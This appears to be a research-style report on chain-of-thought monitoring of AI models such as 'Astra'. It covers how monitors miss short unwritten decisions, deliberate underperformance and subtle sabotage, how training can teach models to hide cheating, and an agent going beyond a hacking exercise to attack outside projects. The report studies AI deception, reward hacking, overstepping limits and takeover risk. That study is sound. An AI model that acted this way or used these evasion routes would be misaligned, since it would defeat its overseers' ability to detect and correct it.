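The fall in the first row is mostly because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought were shorter than Sol's at the same reasoning setting, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. In two of the test environments, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as Sol. In these cases, something in the prompt had shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a plausible explanation unrelated to it.

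The improvement in the second row is partly real, because in some tests Astra's final answers disclosed more about what had influenced them. But in one test Astra did better only because it was worse than Sol at hiding a leak, and in two others most of the difference came from the monitor misjudging Sol.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, Astra often got past those that read only its reasoning, but monitors that also saw its actions caught nearly all of its sabotage attempts. Deliberate underperformance was much harder to catch. A wrong answer given on purpose looks the same as an honest mistake, so a monitor may be unable to tell them apart unless the reasoning shows that the error was deliberate.

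OpenAI also tested how much Astra could hide by asking it to secretly solve a difficult maths problem while working on a programming task. It used only problems for which Astra needed at least 1,000 tokens. Astra solved some of them, but a monitor that saw both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. The monitor was looking for irrelevant maths, which made detection easier. Still, this is good evidence that Astra can't yet hide long reasoning that it needs to write down.

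In November 2026, OpenAI reported that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was even better in some tests at evading monitors that read its chain of thought. It also reported that monitors that saw the model's actions as well could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

These results complicate OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better than Sol. OpenAI had both models continue 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to coding agents, using simulated tool results. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or turning off monitoring, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. Astra may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. Worse detection could explain the whole difference only if the monitor were less than half as likely to detect Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely for actions as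 visible as deleting data but more plausible for subtle sabotage of a research project.

The number of flags also sets an upper limit on the false alarm rate. Even if all 34 were mistakes, the monitor would have raised a false alarm in only about 0.06 per cent of Astra's runs, far below the 1 per cent in the invented example. The number of flags does not show how many serious cases the monitor missed.

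### Text that helps a plan without revealing it

OpenAI suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that Astra can do without its chain of thought. This doesn't follow from the maths test, because a harmful task may require written reasoning without requiring the model to write anything incriminating.

Suppose the database agent also meant to keep a hidden copy of the company's data. It would need to know how much space each machine had and how long a transfer would take, but it would write this down for the legitimate move anyway. Only the decision to keep the copy would be incriminating, and that decision is simple enough to make without writing. A monitor could therefore miss it, even though the plan as a whole required text. In the maths test, by contrast, the secret task itself required written reasoning.

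Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested a harmless version of this problem. They gave Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 models tasks such as diagnosing thyroid disease from a patient's details, and counted the chain of thought as necessary if the model had less than a 1 per cent chance of giving the same answer without it. In those cases, the model couldn't have settled on the diagnosis first and written the reasoning to justify it.

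They then removed individual details and checked how often the diagnosis changed, using the same calculation as in the hint example. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 per cent of the correct diagnoses that needed a chain of thought, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24 per cent. The models' reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues conclude that asking whether a task needs written reasoning isn't enough, and they distinguish four levels of necessity. The table illustrates these levels with a database agent that has a hidden preference for keeping its access to the company's machines.

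| Level | What the model needs the text for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The agent could choose a method without writing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The agent has to write out the downtimes, but its preference can affect the final choice separately |
| 2 | Processing the influence the monitor is looking for | The preference slightly biases many of the written estimates, and can't act apart from them |
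| 3 | Many forward passes in a row devoted mainly to that influence | The agent works out in detail how to keep its access |

The models' reasoning left out important influences at levels 0, 1 and 2. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 if the reasoning is long enough, unless training has taught the model to hide its reasoning, the model is very good at controlling what it writes, or the text is illegible. They think the successful tests by Emmons and colleagues were probably at level 3.

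A detailed plan for a takeover would probably be at level 3, because predicting people's responses and adapting to them would take a lot of text. But a steady preference for options that leave an agent with more access might never get past level 1 or 2. If thousands of agents had this preference, people could gradually lose control without any agent writing a plan that a monitor could find. The medical experiments show that a model can leave this kind of influence out of reasoning that it needed to write, but they don't show that models have a preference for more access.

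### Whether a monitor recognizes what it reads

Even if a model writes down everything that matters, the monitor has to understand it. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well monitors find mistakes in written reasoning. Three leading models wrote 237 solutions to 79 very hard physics problems, and eight other models looked for the first false step in each solution. The researchers had used physicists' annotations and a debate between two AI models to work out where the mistakes were.

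The most interesting solutions had a correct answer but contained a false step. They resemble cases where an agent produces an acceptable result in an unacceptable way, because the problem can't be detected from the result alone.

The monitors had an average balanced accuracy of 64 per cent when they could not see the correct answers, where 50 per cent is chance. Balanced accuracy averages how often a monitor flags faulty solutions and how often it passes sound ones. The monitors' average rose to 80 per cent when they could see the correct answers, but they improved only at flagging solutions with wrong answers. They were no better, and possibly slightly worse, at finding false steps that led to a correct answer, though only 24 solutions had such steps.

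The researchers then gave the monitors false information. When told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, the monitors flagged the solution 66 percentage points less often than when they were given the true answer. When shown a sound solution but told that a different, wrong answer was correct, they flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often. In 83 per cent of the newly flagged cases, they marked a correct step in the middle of the reasoning as wrong.

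The monitors were therefore relying heavily on whether the conclusion matched the answer they had been given. A safety test that gave a monitor information about the outcome could overstate the monitor's ability in the same way. Someone monitoring a new plan has no answer to check it against, and its consequences may not appear for months.

Recognizing a harmful plan may be easier than finding a mistake in advanced physics, because a monitor can look for words about disabling a security system, for example. Detecting subtle sabotage is more like finding a physics mistake, because the monitor has to decide whether a technical choice was reasonable. The physicists' annotations and the AI debate agreed on whether a solution contained a mistake only 79 per cent of the time. When both marked a step as false, it was the same step only about half the time.

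### Breaking the rules in plain sight

Monitoring can fail even if the text is clear and the monitor understands it, because a person or a system still has to respond. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of whether Astra stays within its instructions show how this might happen.

The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident and earlier attempts had failed. Other language models simulated all the tools, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. In some runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and attacked outside software projects in the simulation, for example by trying to get malicious code into them. Financial Express reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol.

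Clearer instructions greatly reduced misbehavior. In one set of runs that OpenAI described, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled this out more explicitly. In another set that Financial Express described, completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when the instructions said that anything not listed was off limits.

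Astra's reasoning often contained warning signs of misbehaviour. The institute looked closely at a group of runs in which misbehaviour was especially likely. Astra considered what it was allowed to do in every run, yet it often then attacked targets outside the exercise. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81 per cent of cases. In 27 per cent, it went ahead although it had received only automated messages, and its reasoning sometimes showed that it knew they were automated.

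Astra also often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified details that showed it was. If it attacks only targets it correctly identifies as fake, these results are much weaker evidence of what it would do to real ones. But the institute notes that other companies' models have wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond their instructions.

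A monitor reading these runs could have raised an alarm when Astra first considered going beyond the exercise. The alarm would have helped only if it stopped the agent or reached someone who could. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also discussed their work openly on a message board, but the outside investigators read those discussions only afterwards.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to customers' use of Astra. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a conversation if it detects a serious problem. OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes, because it runs alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance. If the database agent shuts down the wrong machine, an alarm a minute later can limit the damage but can't prevent the shutdown. Making the agent wait for approval would avoid this, but it would also slow down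 thousands of harmless commands.

The monitor also can't always pause a conversation. When customers connect their own software to Astra in certain ways, requests arrive separately, and the monitor can't link them into a complete record. It can still alert the customer, who then has to act.

Outsiders may have even less evidence. The institute had planned to monitor some of its hacking tests through summaries of Astra's reasoning, because ordinary users don't see the full text. In long runs, up to 80 per cent of the summaries were missing.

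### What reading activations adds

Monitors can also examine a network's activations, which could reveal thinking that never reaches the text, including the short decisions that chain-of-thought monitors miss.

The usual tool is an activation classifier, a small program trained on examples to recognize a particular pattern in a model's activations. OpenAI added such classifiers starting with GPT-5.6 to help detect people using its models for cyberattacks. For Astra, OpenAI describes a system that checks for signs that the model is about to produce harmful content. If the system finds them, it can stop sending text before the user has read the dangerous part, while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful.

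These classifiers detect harmful content, which is much easier to define than a plan. Developers can collect many examples of models writing about cyberattacks, but they have no examples of a model planning a successful takeover. A classifier trained on substitutes, such as examples from models that researchers told to plot, might detect only that kind of plotting. Developers also have to train a new classifier for each model, because the patterns differ between models.

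A pattern in the activations may not affect what the model does. For example, classifiers could detect rhymes in the activations, but most models didn't use them. A classifier that finds signs of a plan therefore shows only that the information is present, and researchers would have to alter that information to find out whether it affects the model's behavior.

| What the monitor reads | What it can add | What it can miss |
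|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Predictions, reasons and doubts, sometimes before the agent acts | Short unwritten decisions and influences the model leaves out |
| Actions | Commands and their results, even if the model writes no reasoning | Deliberate mistakes that look honest, and steps that are harmful only in combination |
| Activations | Signs of thoughts that the model never writes down | Patterns that nobody has trained a classifier to recognize |

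Activations alone would be a poor record of a long written plan, because each forward pass may contain only a small part of it. A classifier on those activations would be more useful for checking points where the text looks suspicious or is strangely empty.

The monitorability tests could also measure whether activation monitors catch anything that text monitors miss, because Guan and colleagues designed the tests to work with any kind of evidence, including activations. The Astra comparison can't show how much activations would help, because none of its three kinds of monitor had access to them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the decline in Astra's monitorability makes it important to develop ways of checking models beyond reading the chain of thought, and the company is investigating activation monitoring as one of them.

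## How training changes what stays visible

OpenAI tried to keep its models' reasoning honest by rewarding only the results of a chain of thought, never the text itself. As Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind*, this gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad ideas or aims in the text. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to protect this arrangement, and partly to stop others from training models on the text.

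Pachocki also says OpenAI can rely on this kind of monitoring less and less, for three reasons:

- Models now work in more complex settings, where their reasoning blends with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the line between text they grade and text they leave alone.
- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
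- Better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

### Two stand-ins for monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examines how each stage of a model's development affects how much the model can do without written reasoning and how controllable its chain of thought is. CoT controllability is how often a model can change the form or content of its chain of thought when told to, while still doing the task. Either ability could make a plan disappear from the text, because the model could plan without writing the plan down or write something else instead.

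| Stage of development | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Models that predict text better can do more without written reasoning |
| Architecture | Some changes also let models do more without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | It can increase controllability |
| Training on text that models wrote | It can increase controllability |

OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. It says a model's ability to hide its reasoning is an imperfect measure of monitorability, since the model might never use that ability. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests.

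### Doing more between one word and the next

Developers measure pretraining by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so a lower number is better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote in November 2026, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99, GPT-4 at about 0.91 and the company's recent models below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 per cent, GPT-4 about 40 per cent and the recent models above 45 per cent.

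Training a network to predict text better can reduce its need for written reasoning, because people often leave out their working. For example, a textbook may print the answer to an exercise straight after the question. To predict that answer, the network has to work it out in a single forward pass or have memorized it. A network that gets better at working out answers this way can do more reasoning between one word and the next in any task.

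The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that a model's log-perplexity after pretraining correlates strongly with what the finished model can do without a chain of thought. A correlation across successive models is weak evidence of causation, because newer models are better at almost everything. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi on Substack) raises the same doubt about Pachocki's suggestion that lower perplexity explains OpenAI's recent results in mathematics. The lifecycle study makes the stronger claim that lower perplexity improves unwritten reasoning.

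Pachocki has proposed that companies agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the same kind of curve for his company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on log-perplexity alone would therefore slow the growth of unwritten reasoning, but a company could stay under it while reinforcement learning made its models better at controlling their text.

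### Rewards on the reasoning itself

Suppose a monitor reads the database agent's reasoning during training and penalizes any mention of keeping a hidden copy of the data. The agent can avoid the penalty by giving up the hidden copy or by keeping it without mentioning it, so training may teach either behavior.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's experiments with a model that cheated on programming tasks. The researchers found that penalizing the model for thinking about cheating could teach it to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor then detected fewer bad thoughts, although the cheating continued. This result is a large part of why developers try not to grade reasoning.

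In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) deliberately created an extreme case by training a small Qwen model to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor of its reasoning. The version they selected cheated on 86.3 per cent of tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4 per cent of the cheating.

Developers have also graded reasoning by accident. During reinforcement learning for some recent OpenAI models, the language models that graded each attempt could see its chain of thought. OpenAI found this when it built a system to scan earlier training runs. The affected grader scored 1.5 per cent of attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* notes that Anthropic exposed reasoning in the same way in 8 per cent of training episodes for Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

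OpenAI thinks the mistake did little damage. Seeing the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grader's scores, and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also deliberately graded reasoning in experiments. All but one of these experiments put pressure on more samples than the training of any released model had, and various properties of the reasoning did not change.

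Redwood Research, which read the analysis before publication, mostly agreed with it. The evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern its reviewer would otherwise have had about the models. But Redwood cautioned that even very weak pressure could matter in a very long training run. If a model mentioned a power-seeking goal in 0.1 per cent of the affected attempts, and the grader penalised it only in those cases, that would be 15 in every million attempts overall. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) Over time, the model might stop mentioning the goal without changing its reasoning in any other way, so its monitorability score would stay the same.

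The reviewer estimated a chance of perhaps 3 per cent that the mistake had suppressed something of this kind. If it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. But developers would have lost the earlier evidence that the model had the goal, and later models trained on its outputs might inherit the problem.

### Pressure from rewards on outputs

Training can change a model's reasoning even if developers don't grade it, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. If training penalizes the database agent for sounding unsure to customers, the agent might learn a general habit of not expressing doubt, and stop writing "20 per cent chance of failure" in its own notes too.

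Redwood Research says researchers have observed this kind of spillover and suggests it could easily affect monitorability more than the small amount of accidental grading did. Redwood therefore warns activists and company staff against focusing too much on keeping graders from seeing the chain of thought.

Agent scaffolds make the problem harder to avoid. When the database agent sends a subagent an assignment, the message is both part of its plan and an output that developers may need to supervise. If they reward polite, harmless-looking messages, they also reward plans that look harmless. This is the first of Pachocki's three reasons.

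Rewarding only results doesn't guarantee readable text either, because a model can earn the reward with wording that it can use but people can't follow. In his talk, Korbak listed drift away from legible English among the threats to monitoring.

However, according to *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), training on results can also improve monitorability without anyone aiming for it. One plausible reason is that a model often gets more answers right if it works through a problem in writing and uses what it wrote. Training then strengthens the connection between the text and the answer that a monitor depends on.

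### Penalties on length

Long chains of thought are slow and expensive, so developers sometimes reward a model for getting the right answer in fewer tokens. The model learns to drop steps it doesn't need to reach the answer. A monitor may need some of those steps, which would help explain why Guan and colleagues found shorter chains harder to monitor.

Anwar and colleagues measured how a length penalty affected OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. Another language model rated each chain of thought from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it contained all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a chain rated low on either gets a low score.

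| Test | Before the penalty | After 100 training steps | After 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |

The drops are small, but so was the amount of training. Because the scores are averages, a penalty could also remove a rare but important remark without changing them much. For example, the database agent could drop "the customer might not notice the copy" from a long plan and lose almost no coverage.

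### Training on text that models wrote

Developers often train a new model partly on the outputs of older ones, and the new model can pick up their habits, including any habit of leaving things out of written reasoning. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI sometimes trains its models this way, so a fault in one model's reasoning could reach its successors even after OpenAI has fixed the cause. The original fault might also be very hard to find by then.

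A reader of the review suggested that the older model need not have a fault. A model trained on examples of tidy reasoning may learn to make its own reasoning look tidy, and leave out things it would otherwise have written. The reader wasn't sure how much this mattered in practice.

The lifecycle study gives a more direct reason for concern, since it found that text written by models can increase controllability. Anwar and colleagues also worked with a model whose reasoning had become less informative after training on synthetic documents. The model generalized from what it had read, without any reward on its reasoning. This might happen by accident if ordinary training data contain many descriptions of how AI companies monitor reasoning.

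### Why controllability fell in March and rose by November

The lifecycle study seems to contradict earlier work by some of the same people. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks for measuring controllability. Each task combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. No current frontier model followed the instruction more than 15.4 per cent of the time.

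The models usually understood their instructions. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already written the word and then used it four more times. Models followed such instructions much better in their final answers, where they succeeded between 37.8 and 69.3 per cent of the time.

Larger open models had somewhat more control over their written reasoning, and models had less control when they reasoned for longer. Telling a model that someone was monitoring it raised its controllability score by up to four percentage points. Reinforcement learning lowered controllability, which fell by more than a factor of ten during training in the open model OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math.

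Six months later, the scores for OpenAI's own models looked very different. Financial Express reports the results for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Instructions about the reasoning followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Comparing chains of similar length matters because Astra writes less than Sol and shorter reasoning is easier to control, so Astra's brevity could otherwise account for some of the difference. Matching length may also make the gap look too small. If Astra writes 1,000 tokens only on harder problems, then at that length it was following instructions under harder conditions than Sol was.

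Both findings about reinforcement learning can be true. The March result comes from one small model trained on mathematics. Rewarding correct answers doesn't teach a model to follow instructions about its reasoning, and this kind of training may lock the model into whatever style of reasoning works best. OpenAI trains its own models to follow instructions, use tools and work with other agents, among other things. A model that learns to adapt its messages to its instructions might also learn to adapt its reasoning. In September, Korbak said that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models.

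This explanation fits the results, but OpenAI wrote in March that it didn't know why controllability was so low or whether it would stay that way. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on the model and on what the training rewards.

Following an instruction to avoid a word is also very different from hiding a plan. The easiest way for a model to hide its reasoning is to write less of it. Financial Express reports that Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that its reasoning was being monitored, and that some of its successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning, only tool calls.

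### The dispute over Astra's decline

OpenAI attributes most of the fall in Astra's monitorability to the model's greater intelligence. Korbak, who was still at the company in September, said that he and his colleagues did not blame changes in architecture or direct pressure on the reasoning. He also said that controllability had correlated strongly with the ability to reason without text across several generations of models.

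The history of OpenAI's pretraining fits this account. Mowshowitz points out that log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. If better pretraining reduces the need for written reasoning, monitorability should have held up for several years and then fallen, as it seems to have done. The perplexity scores might be misleading, though. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it measured perplexity on a small amount of text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

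Mowshowitz accepts that capability explains much of Astra's decline but doesn't think it explains all of it. The fall was larger than earlier trends suggested, and he knows of nobody who predicted it. He also sees the reversal in the effect of reinforcement learning as a sign that something else changed. The possible causes he lists include recurrent depth, accidental pressure on the reasoning like that which had already occurred at Anthropic, and training data that now contain extensive discussion of monitoring AI reasoning.

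He also notes that the decline was concentrated in tests where a model might have a reason to hide its thinking, such as tests of sabotage or destructive actions. Astra could have learned when to hide its reasoning. But the tests also differ in how much written reasoning they require, and a more capable model would stop writing out its reasoning first in the tests that require the least.

Sol's controllability score was already more than nine times as high as GPT-5.5 Thinking's, so the rise began before Astra, which is evidence that Astra's architecture is not the only cause. The lifecycle study also finds effects from architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data, which weakens the claim that intelligence alone is responsible. These causes overlap, since more reinforcement learning makes models more capable and also changes how they write.

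If a particular training method caused much of the decline, OpenAI could change the method. It has said it is investigating whether it can reverse the rise in controllability in future models. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI's explanation the worst case, because it would mean that every more capable model will be harder to monitor.

### Training models to be monitorable

Pachocki does not think the decline is inevitable. He hopes to learn how different training objectives interact and to train monitors that combine the chain of thought with the network's activations. He also expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit general progress in AI.

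Anwar and colleagues tried a more direct remedy, an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about what the model does next. It uses no monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to fool. For each prompt, the model makes several attempts, and each attempt earns a reward of

(log p − log m) / n

Here p is the probability of the attempt's output given its own reasoning, m is the average probability of that output given each attempt's reasoning, and n is the number of tokens in the output. Suppose the database agent makes four attempts, and one chooses backup and replay. That choice has a probability of 90 per cent given its own reasoning and 10 per cent given the reasoning from each of the other three. The average is 30 per cent, so the numerator is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reasoning had been so vague that it could have led to any choice, all four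 probabilities would be equal and the reward would be zero.

A model could exploit this reward by inventing a private code, such as starting its reasoning with "well" whenever it is going to choose the live switch. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalize a model for changing which outputs tend to follow a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrate the reward on the least informative attempts, so a model can't raise its average by improving reasoning that was already clear.

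In the model that had learned to write less, this training recovered 56 per cent of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond while keeping 80 per cent of the reduction in length. It recovered 42 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 24 per cent on AIME, neither of which the model had trained on. It did not meaningfully increase the model's ability to control its reasoning, which is a good sign because training for clearer text could also have taught the model to manipulate that text.

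The model that had learned to evade a monitor gives a harder test:

| Version of the model | Tasks where it cheated | Tasks it really solved | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| With the new reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| With the new reward and the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

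The penalty made the monitor more useful overall, because false alarms stayed rare and the model solved more tasks. The monitor still missed more than 60 per cent of the remaining cheating. Most of the improvement came from the model cheating less often, which the training didn't directly reward. Anwar and colleagues distinguish between a model that reveals what it was already doing and one that changes its reasoning and behaviour, but their reward doesn't favour either.

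In three tests on models with undamaged reasoning, the method also made monitors of both text and activations better at predicting unsafe behaviour. This is good evidence that developers can increase monitorability as well as reduce it, at least in models much less capable than Astra.

But the reward measures only how well the written reasoning predicts the output, and it can't make a model depend on that reasoning. A database agent with a hidden preference for keeping its access could still earn a high reward by writing only about downtime, as long as the text led clearly to its choice.
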